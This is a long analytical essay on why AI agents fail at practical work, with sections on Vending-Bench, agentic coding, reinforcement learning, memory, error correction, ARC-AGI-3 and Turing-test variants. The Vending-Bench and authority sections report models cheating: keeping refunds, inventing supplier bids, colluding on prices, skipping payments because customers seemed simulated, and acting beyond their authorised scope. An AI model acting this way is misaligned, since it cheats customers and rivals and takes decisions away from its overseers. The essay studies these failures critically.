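A bun that costs 12 kronor and sells for 40 is worth ordering even if it has only a 31% chance of selling. The case for ordering is stronger if customers who find no food don't buy coffee either. A current language model could easily do this calculation in an exam. But Mona's records included the cost of wasted pastries and not the lost sales, because the till doesn't register people who leave without buying anything. The baristas could see those people leave, but the wall telephone they were supposed to use to tell Mona about such things only repeated an automatic message about opening hours.

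### Vending-Bench

Real shops are slow and expensive to run, and no two are alike. Andon Labs also has a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. In the original version, Backlund and Petersson (2025) found that every model had some runs that collapsed. An agent might misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then drift into a long series of messages that had little to do with the business. These collapses didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a lack of space doesn't seem to explain them.

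The current version is harder, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that, early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, which suggests that agents could do much better, although the figure is calculated and no person has achieved it.

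Newer models haven't always earned more. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessors. In late July or early August, Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average of $11,182, about 18% of the estimate. But Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in this run Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 operated competing machines on the same street and could email one another. Rivals can take away customers or agree to keep prices high, so the score may not be comparable with scores from agents that ran a business alone.

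Andon Labs has found that agents are getting better at staying on track for the whole simulated year, and thinks that part of the remaining gap is analytical. This suggests that current agents don't fail only at execution. Finding the best prices and the cheapest honest supplier is partly a mathematical problem, and the agents aren't solving it very well.

Several of the best-scoring agents also cheated. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar but kept the money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Opus 4.8 earned less, and Andon Labs found no deception in its runs, though it still fixed prices with competitors.

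In the real shops the agents erred in the opposite direction, giving away stock and excusing late employees. This may be because models can recognise the simulation. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a post from Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. Different instructions and models may also play a part. Whatever the reason, a high score on Vending-Bench is poor evidence of how an agent would treat actual customers, and the score includes some money that an honest shopkeeper would have paid back.

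### A program in eleven days

Agents have had far more success with some large software projects. In July 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner reported moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The job covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days. It used about 50 agent workflows, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising them. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could write or even read carefully.

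The figures are Sumner's own, and he has a stake in them because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. They also don't separate what the agents got right by themselves from what he had to correct. But even if he corrected a great deal, the agents must have done most of the work.

In the same month, Kirgis et al. reported a very different outcome in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two machine learning papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same.

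Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question differently. It would help to know how often they would have rejected a competent human team's work. Still, the engineering was evidently not what held the agents back.

Sumner's agents had a detailed standard to work towards, which the research agents lacked. The old version of Bun already did what the new version was supposed to do, so any difference in behaviour meant that something was wrong, and tests could often show which part. An agent could correct a mistake within minutes, before other work depended on it. Sumner had also settled the aim before the agents started. In open-ended research, someone has to decide which experiments would answer the question and when the evidence is good enough, and no program can check those decisions.

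A shop falls somewhere between the two. Its profit is a clear measure of success, but the results come in slowly and don't show which decision caused a loss. After five months, Luna's balance was down $40,000, and Luna couldn't tell from that number alone whether the cause was the candles, the missing price tags or the book priced at nearly twice the normal amount.

We can't attribute the difference between Bun and the research papers to tests alone, because the projects also differed in subject, in who judged them and probably in how much supervision they had. But METR found the same contrast, with models doing worse on tasks that required judgement. Before giving an agent a large job, a company would do well to ask whether it has anything like Bun's old code to check the work against.

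### Staying within one's authority

An agent that breaks the £5,000 spending limit to replace the late wheel hubs has not done the job well, even if the hubs arrive on Friday. The company set the limit so that a manager could decide on large purchases, and the agent has taken that decision away from them.

Claudius had trouble with this even when it was trying to help. After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, it tried to hire the employee as a security guard at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. On another occasion, staff were voting on a name for the chief executive agent. One of them convinced Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion. Claudius then announced that this colleague was the actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to take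 back control.

A more capable model isn't necessarily better in this respect. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Even rare lapses of this kind matter. In a department that places 2,000 orders a year, an agent that exceeded its authority on one order in a thousand would do so about twice, and one of those times it might make a purchase the company can't cancel.

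Companies can reduce the risk by having a person approve important actions, as Anthropic did with Claudius's purchases and Andon Labs did with Luna's dismissal of the employee who kept arriving late. But approval doesn't help when the agent fails to propose something it should. Luna let the lateness go on for months before anyone at the lab prompted it, and an approval step for Mona's orders would not have kept the café supplied with buns, because Mona had stopped ordering them.

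## Why does skill at answering questions not carry over to getting things done?

Mona let the Stockholm café run out of food, though ordering buns would have been easy as an exam problem. Researchers and critics have offered five main explanations for failures of this kind. The agent may lack information that people at work carry in their heads. Its training may have rewarded other skills. It may be unable to learn from experience, to notice its own mistakes, or to perceive and act well enough for the task. Several explanations can be true at once, but they have different remedies; better notes, for example, would not help an agent that misreads the screen.

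### Missing context

At work, much of the information that an exam question would state is known only to colleagues, for example which supplier's delivery dates nobody believes, or which manager expects a phone call before any change to an order. A new agent knows none of this and often has no reason to suspect that it exists.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues tested whether models do worse on the same tasks when the instructions arrive over several messages. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing a function or a database query into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. Across 15 models, scores fell by an average of 39%. When the models got the same pieces in a single message, they did about 95% as well as with the original instructions, so the rewording did little harm. The models tended to guess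 at missing details, commit to an answer too early and then build on it.

Missing context slows people down too. Kwa and colleagues found that skilled contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems in its code.

But agents often fail even when all the information they need is available. The models in Laban's experiment had received every piece of it by the last message. The briefs in the Remote Labor Index are complete, and agents still fail most of the projects. In the OSWorld 2.0 purchasing task, the approval that Claude Opus 4.7 missed was in the company chat. Writing down more of what a company's staff know only helps if the agent looks in the right place at the right moment.

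### What training rewards

Developers teach models to solve hard problems mainly through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries something, a program scores the result, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a common version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, the model writes a batch of solutions to one maths problem, say 16. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward *r* of 1 or 0. Each solution *i* then gets a score, its *advantage*:

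$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

If four of the 16 solutions are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right solutions get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The software makes every word of the right solutions slightly more probable and every word of the wrong ones slightly less so. A pointless detour in a right solution gets the same boost as the step that solved the problem, and such accidents average out only over many problems. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

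If the task is to run a shop for six months, a batch of 16 would need 16 identical shops on the same street with the same customers. The reward would arrive after six months, long enough to run a ten-minute coding task 26,000 times in a row.

The reward would also give almost no information about which decisions were good. Suppose the shopkeeper makes 1,000 decisions, each equally likely to be good or bad, and each good one adds £10 to the profit. The other 999 decisions make the profit vary by about £158 from one shop to the next, so it would take thousands of shops to detect the £10 from any single decision.

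In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task has to be checkable and also "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of an agent can practise it from the same starting point. It is easy to check whether an agent has bought the right item on Amazon, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Patel thinks this partly explains why AI had improved more slowly at using computers than at coding.

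DeepSeek's models offer some of the clearest evidence of what checkable rewards do. In January 2025, the company reported that training a model with automatic checks and no worked examples raised its accuracy on a maths competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, R1's lead was much smaller, at 49.2% to 42.0%. DeepSeek said it had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because they take a long time to check. Maths and programming differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the smaller lead in programming is what the theory predicts.

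Programming is also the best reason to doubt that slow checks are a lasting obstacle, because agents have improved enormously at it since then, as METR's time horizons show. Developers can also build practice versions of ordinary software, as OSWorld 2.0 did, and Patel himself expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can write such copies. A practice version of an election campaign or a court case is much harder to imagine. For those, developers are relying on agents to apply habits learned elsewhere, such as trying another approach after a setback. Patel considers it an open empirical question whether these habits carry over.

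### Memory and learning on the job

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so working on a task doesn't change the model. Whatever an agent learns on the job has to fit in its *context window*, the amount of text the model can process at once. Researchers call the ability to keep improving through experience *continual learning*.

Context takes up a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Meta's Llama 3 70B model stores 320 kilobytes for every token (a word or part of a word) in its context. At that rate, an hour of video, which is about a million tokens, takes up 320 gigabytes. Harnesses therefore summarize old material, which developers call *compaction*, or let the agent keep notes. Patel doubts that notes can teach a skill. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt and then passing that student's notes to the next beginner.

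Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much agents learn from experience by running each system twice, once with its history and once starting afresh on every problem. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database whose columns have cryptic names. An agent that remembers what the names mean needs fewer searches, until halfway through, when the researchers rename the tables. If the average reward is *r*<sub>with</sub> with the history and *r*<sub>without</sub> without it, and *r*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible, then

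$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

A model that learns nothing has a gain of zero, however high its score. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, had a gain of 25.4%, and the same model with a notepad had a gain of 18.2%. A system that maintained a "playbook" of lessons had a gain of only 8.6% and cost more than any other. Agents often kept an early wrong belief even when feedback contradicted it.

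So the agents did learn, but the systems designed to manage memory did worse than keeping everything. The 25.4% doesn't mean that agents learn a quarter as much as a person would, because the maximum may be impossible for anyone to reach.

Newer results also show partial success. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, where later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best system cleared 47.7% of the levels but finished all five in only 23.3% of the tasks. Some of those failures may reflect harder work at the later levels. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents that kept lessons from their mistakes did better when they retried the same tasks. The share of previously failed tasks that they solved three times in a row rose from 9.7% to 18.9%.

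However, difficulty learning on the job may not be agents' main limitation. In a reply published by Dwarkesh Podcast, a reader of an earlier essay by Patel argued that AI fails at most useful tasks for some other reason, often because the agent gets confused within the first few hours. Agents have improved a lot since then, but Opus 4.7 did not need months of experience to notice an approval in the chat. Luna's forgotten attendance policy is a different case, because the notes existed but had no effect.

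### Noticing one's own mistakes

An agent that makes a mistake may also become more likely to make another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a number. Each turn, it receives one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

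To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did on turn 100. They call this effect *self-conditioning*. A language model learns to continue a text consistently with what came before, so wrong sums in the history make another wrong sum more likely. Larger models handled long histories better, but earlier errors still made them less accurate.

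Rewriting the history was important because errors can also cluster when some stretches of a task are harder than others. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that a step was 2.87 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a right one, but this correlation can't show whether the earlier error caused the later one.

The effect as first described does not seem to hold for newer models. Sinha and colleagues themselves found that versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) found that models were less likely to repeat mistakes they were prone to make in games when they could see the failed move than when the researchers deleted it. But seeing a failed move they would never have chosen themselves made them more likely to repeat it. Experiments that insert artificial errors may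 therefore exaggerate the problem.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in tasks where an earlier agent had already saved a wrong value. The models got 66% of the remaining items right when given a truthful note about the error, compared with 51% when given an uninformative note. Editing the history to show that the agent had saved the right value lowered their accuracy from 50% to 44%. The edited history was also false, so this isn't a pure test of self-conditioning, but the results suggest that hiding mistakes from current models is a bad way to protect them from it.

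AI agents still have trouble noticing mistakes that produce no error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) interfered with one tool result per task. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% overstates how often they spotted the fault. Models that reason first were slightly worse at noticing faults than their ordinary versions. The six models tested were not the strongest available, and a person might also have missed some of the altered numbers.

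Models are worse at noticing errors in their own work than in someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), many models failed to correct errors in their own answers that they did correct when the same errors came from someone else. Claude Sonnet 4 had a "blind spot" of 41.4% by this measure. The models were able to correct themselves, because inserting a word such as "But" after the error often prompted a correction. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) suggests having the model review its work in a fresh session, where it reads the work as if someone else had done it. However, long records are harder to review. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were 11 to 22 percentage points worse at finding the first error in the longest quarter of runs.

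*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), the most demanding recent test, collected 129 real errors by AI agents, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, and had 12 models take over after the error. A full recovery required fixing the error, finishing the task and telling the customer, if there was one. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and 27% when given repair instructions. For most models, being told that an error existed, or even where it was, made almost no difference.

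Those percentages understate what the models can do, since 15 of the errors were impossible to fix and the researchers didn't know whether another 57 could be fixed. In the tasks that GPT-6.1 Sol attempted, the best model with instructions recovered 54% of the time when the researchers had demonstrated a fix. In most cases, another model had made the error, so the test doesn't directly measure how models handle their own.

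Better models may be worse at correcting themselves, because the mistakes they still make are subtler, but they can still end up with fewer errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model was right 94% of the time and corrected only 16.7%. After correction, that would leave GPT-3.5 with about 25 wrong answers out of 100 and the strongest model with 5.

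### Perception and action

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could already play checkers and do well on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been under pressure to see, move and survive for hundreds of millions of years, and the human brain has inherited the results. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old. People find seeing easy because the brain has large, highly refined machinery that does it unconsciously, and they find algebra hard because they have no such machinery for it. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it needs, and engineers find seeing harder to reproduce than algebra.

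Researchers can separate perception from reasoning by giving a model the same puzzle in two forms. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues did this in 2025 with puzzles similar to ARC-AGI's. OpenAI's o3 solved about three-quarters of them when it received the coloured grids as text, but fewer than a third when it received them as pictures, even with image-analysis tools. Each puzzle had the same rule in both forms, so most of the difference must come from reading the grid from the picture.

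The evolutionary explanation fits hand-written programs better than systems that learn from data. Programmers couldn't describe how they recognised a face, but a system that learns from data doesn't need such a description. Machines now recognise faces and transcribe speech very well, even though both skills rest on ancient parts of the brain. The supply of training data may explain more, because the internet holds an enormous amount of text and very few recordings of what a hand feels when it picks up an egg.

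The paradox may also partly reflect which tasks people discuss. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested it systematically, and that researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Leaving those tasks out makes the rest appear to form a pattern.

Poor perception still hinders AI in some jobs, as the misplaced clicks in OSWorld-Pro and the crude ring in the Remote Labor Index show. But it can't explain Mona's failures, because Mona worked entirely with text and numbers.

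### ARC-AGI-3 as a test

ARC-AGI-3 helps separate these explanations because several of them do not apply to it. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by exploring, and then reach the goal. The score depends on how few actions this takes compared with people. Models receive each screen as text, so perception plays little part. There are no colleagues with unstated knowledge, and the game responds to every move immediately.

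OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

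In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on games it doesn't publish. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning between turns, in a form that outsiders can't read, and uses OpenAI's compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
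| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap is just as striking within each row. Astra did better with its memory intact and no extra reasoning than with a poor memory and maximum reasoning. The model's weights were the same in both columns, so it already had the ability to solve nearly all the games but lacked continuity in the Standard harness.

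The model matters too. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra later scored 62.7%. Even when its reasoning was kept, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which combines the effects of a better model and a better harness. OpenAI also trains its models to work with the kind of memory the adapter provides, so it makes more sense to treat the model and its memory as one system than to ask which of them limits performance.

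ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the Standard harness. It argues that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and people at work often have to take over a job from someone else's notes. Astra recorded the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans in its own compact notation, but it still lost more than a third of its score. Asawa and colleagues likewise found that a notepad is worse than a full history.

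The result is good evidence that memory within a session had been holding agents back, but much weaker evidence about the other causes. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and they return a new screen after each action, whereas an agent running a café may get no feedback when a customer leaves hungry. ARC Prize warns that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Can models explain procedures they can't carry out?

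Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that the gap between knowing and doing is built into language models. In his opening example, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, yet both could explain perfectly how to compare decimals. He argues that because models learn by predicting the next word, they treat a description of a method and an actual calculation as two kinds of text and develop separate internal pathways for them. He also argues that the network's layers can't perform exact symbolic calculation, so larger models would have the same problem.

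The behaviour Zhang describes is real, but newer evidence counts against a fixed limit. Zhang's analysis excludes models that use tools or structured reasoning, which is how people now use them for serious work. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers in one turn if it had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Zhang regards tools and structured reasoning as ways around the limitation, not a cure. But a person who needs paper to multiply two long numbers can still multiply, and a company has no reason to care whether its agent needs to write out intermediate steps.

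The gap between explaining and doing is easier to find in agents that have to repair something. With repair instructions, the small model gpt-oss-20b told the customer about the error in 61% of Dokme and colleagues' customer-service runs but corrected none of the errors. Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% but completed no recoveries. For customer-service errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1 Sol completed the recovery in 13 of 18 cases. Some models can therefore describe a problem they then fail to fix, but the gap varies greatly between models, which is hard to reconcile with a limit they all share.

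Claudius's return to offering discounts was a different kind of failure. Cancelling a discount code isn't hard, so the cause looks more like a lapse in memory or a failure to resist a request than an inability to follow a procedure.

### The dispute over what is missing

Several critics think language models lack something that more training of the same kind won't supply, though they disagree about what it is. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, emphasises a model of the world. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes systems that predict the consequences of possible actions and plan by comparing them, and he doubts that text can teach this. Gary Marcus has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks don't reliably extend rules beyond their training examples, and he wants to combine the networks with explicit symbols.

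Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, is closer to the developers' view. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away and called the remaining problems "tractable". He listed continual learning among them and described reinforcement learning from final outcomes as "sucking supervision through a straw". Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, said on the same podcast a month later that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

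Patel's case in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) centres on continual learning. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that developers pay other companies to build practice environments for web browsers and Excel, which would be a waste if a system that learns as people do were close. This is a fair point about timing, but a company might sensibly buy these environments and still work on such a system, since an agent that can use Excel now earns money while the research continues.

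Developers reply that scale has solved problems that seemed fundamental before. They argue that longer training tasks and bigger context windows will let an agent learn what it needs within a session, so permanent changes to its weights may be unnecessary. Results on ARC-AGI-3 support them. In the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, but in the adapter Astra used fewer than the median person on 96% of levels. In its notes, Astra described each game as a set of logical rules, which is at least a small version of what LeCun and Marcus say is missing. LeCun and Marcus could fairly answer that a puzzle game is far simpler than a shop.

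Targeted training can also remove a particular weakness quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs of a new test with very hard or impossible tasks, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test itself and later shelved Astra's successor because it failed to stay within its scope, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee the problem is gone.

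The clearest disagreement is over how soon continual learning will arrive. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it may be "not as difficult as it seems", and reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicts a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel expected developers to release something under that name in 2026, but thought that human-level continual learning could take another 5 to 10 years, according to Dwarkesh Podcast. The October results from *Continual Learning Exam* support Patel's view so far, though Douglas's prediction of a "satisfying" solution is too vague for them to settle the matter.

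Patel has also described a possible solution. After a week's work, the training software would adjust the original model until its predictions matched those of the model with the whole week in its context window. This method needs no automatic check of the outcome, and it gives feedback on every word rather than only a single reward at the end. But it can pass on only what the agent understood during the week. If Mona never learned that customers were leaving hungry, the training would teach the next version of Mona to order no buns as well.

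## What would count as acting indistinguishably from a person?

The idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell it from a person comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

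The machine therefore has to fool the interrogator only as often as men do, even if that is less than half the time. If men succeeded in 30% of games, 30% would be enough for the machine. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. Researchers now usually tell the interrogator that one witness is a machine and the other is a person.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. People often mistake this prediction for a pass mark, although a machine that only just fulfilled it would still be identified in seven games out of ten.

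The rules of Turing's imitation game exclude much of what people do. The interrogator can't see, touch or hear the witnesses. They may boast of their strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". Witnesses can also decline to answer. In one of Turing's examples, a witness asked for a sonnet replies that he never could write poetry. In the case of the late wheel hubs, an interrogator could ask what the buyer should do, but couldn't tell the witness to get the hubs delivered.

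### Distinguishing advantage

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, borrow a more exact definition from cryptography. A judge meets either the real thing or an imitator, each with probability one half, and has to say which it is. The imitator passes if

$$\Pr[\text{the judge is right}] \le \frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

The *distinguishing advantage* is the amount by which the judge's accuracy exceeds one half, and ε is the largest advantage the test allows. Turing's prediction corresponds to an ε of 0.2.

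The definition has an odd consequence when a judge does worse than chance. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that interrogators took one language model for the human in 73% of games, so they were right only 27% of the time. The model easily passes by the formula above, but anyone who knew about this tendency could reverse the interrogators' verdicts and be right 73% of the time. The model was therefore distinguishable from the people it played against, even though it was convincing, perhaps more convincing than they were.

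### Who is judging?

One could require that no judge, however clever, do better than chance at telling the imitator from the original. Mitropolsky and colleagues define this standard too, but point out that nobody can test it, because that would mean comparing the two in infinitely many conversations. A practical test therefore has to specify the judge.

A longer conversation helps a judge who knows what to ask. In one experiment, nine language models imitated and judged one another. When Gemini 3.1 Pro pretended to be Claude Opus 4.6, the real Claude Opus 4.6 judged correctly in 40% of games if it could send only one message, and in 90% if it could send three or more. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, remained almost completely fooled by Gemini however many messages it could send.

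People may not be the best judges of whether a person wrote something. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of answers to questions about short stories involving irony or deception. A person had written one answer in each pair and a GPT model the other. When the model was GPT-5, people's sensitivity in picking the human answer was 0.27, where 0 means guessing. GPT-5 scored 2.01 on the same task.

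A simple statistical model that looked at features such as length, punctuation and typing errors told GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a machine whose output really matches people's from one whose judge misses the differences, and GPT-5 was clearly the second kind. People's sensitivity also depended on the wording of the question, rising to 0.77 when they had to pick the AI's answer instead of the person's. These judges only read finished answers, though, while a judge in a conversation can follow up on anything suspicious.

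### For how long?

A small advantage grows if the judge gets more chances. Suppose a judge is right in 55% of sessions, the sessions are independent, and the final verdict is whatever the judge concluded in most of them. The chance that the verdict is right after *n* sessions, where *n* is odd and *p* is the accuracy per session, is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With *p* at 0.55, this comes to about 69% after 25 sessions and 84% after 101. To be right 95% of the time, the judge would need about 270 sessions, which at five minutes each would take less than three working days. The number of sessions needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε², so a judge with an advantage of one percentage point instead of five would need about 25 times as many.

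Real sessions with the same machine are not independent. A judge who is swayed by jokes will be swayed every time, and more sessions won't correct that bias. But a judge who remembers earlier sessions can do much better than a majority vote, for example by asking in June about a sister the witness mentioned in March and finding that the witness now denies having one. One such contradiction can outweigh a hundred pleasant conversations. Mona's employer would have needed only the order for 120 eggs to conclude that Mona was a machine, though a person new to cafés could conceivably have placed it.

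### Through which channel, and compared with whom?

A judge can notice pauses and breathing on a voice call, and in person can hand over a cup of tea to see how it is handled. A machine might therefore pass by text and fail at once by any other channel. Robots still have trouble with household tasks that Turing's typed game leaves out.

The choice of person matters just as much. A judge can excuse nearly all the mistakes of a program that plays a tired thirteen-year-old writing in a second language, but not those of one that plays the company's contract lawyer. Imitating a particular individual is harder still. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that an imitator may pass perfectly if it can study the target beforehand, but fail if it can't. In their proof, the target asks for a password that all its copies know. A wife could test an imitator of her husband in much the same way by asking what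 they argued about on holiday.

Finally, a test must specify what the witness can do. A witness with a bank card, a mailbox and a month to use them can make kinds of mistakes that a witness with only a keyboard cannot. Most tests that researchers and entrepreneurs have proposed since Turing differ from his on this point.

### Longer talk and a body

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet on whether a machine would pass a much harder version of the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil bet that it would. In their version, three judges each interview the machine and three people by text for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in all. To pass, the machine must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must be at least as high as that of two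 of the three people.

A machine has far more time to contradict itself in two hours than in Turing's five minutes. However, the ranking rule is slightly unfair, because someone has to come last and a real person in the machine's place could fail by chance.

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that no conversation is enough, however long. His *Total Turing Test* requires a robot that can do everything people do in the world of objects and other people, and whose behaviour a person can't tell from a real person's. The robot needn't look human, because Harnad thinks appearance is a poor reason to deny that something has a mind. He includes objects in the test because he thinks recognising and handling them is a large part of what minds do.

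Harnad also doubted that a machine without a body could manage the conversation. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would go from one unfamiliar symbol to another without ever reaching a meaning, so he thought that words had to connect somewhere with things the speaker had seen or touched. Evolution also supports this view, since many species can act without language, but he knew of none that can talk without acting. He found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently "till doomsday" about objects it had never encountered.

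Language models have weakened this part of Harnad's argument, because they learn mainly from text yet hold long, coherent conversations about physical objects such as egg cups and bicycles. Harnad could reply that passing for five minutes or two hours doesn't show that a model could pass indefinitely, or that the models' grounding comes from the people who wrote the text. But the case for requiring a body now rests mostly on the fact that people have bodies and use them.

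In a later paper, *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad arranged the possible tests in a hierarchy. The lowest level covers toy fragments of human ability, the next covers conversation with a pen-pal, and the one after that covers everything a robot could do. A higher level requires the machine's internal workings to match a person's, which would concern a neuroscientist but goes beyond acting like a person.

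### Tests of work

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his suggestion to measure progress by the fraction of jobs machines can handle. In lecture slides, Nilsson gave examples including a receptionist, a financial examiner, a cleaner and a roofer's helper, so an AI would need a body to pass the full test.

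Nilsson later relaxed the requirement. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the AI research institute MIRI, he decided that the ability to automate a job would be enough, even if nobody had done so, because many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. The paper suggests a vocational exam for each job. That would make the test easier to run, but it would bring back the limits of exams.

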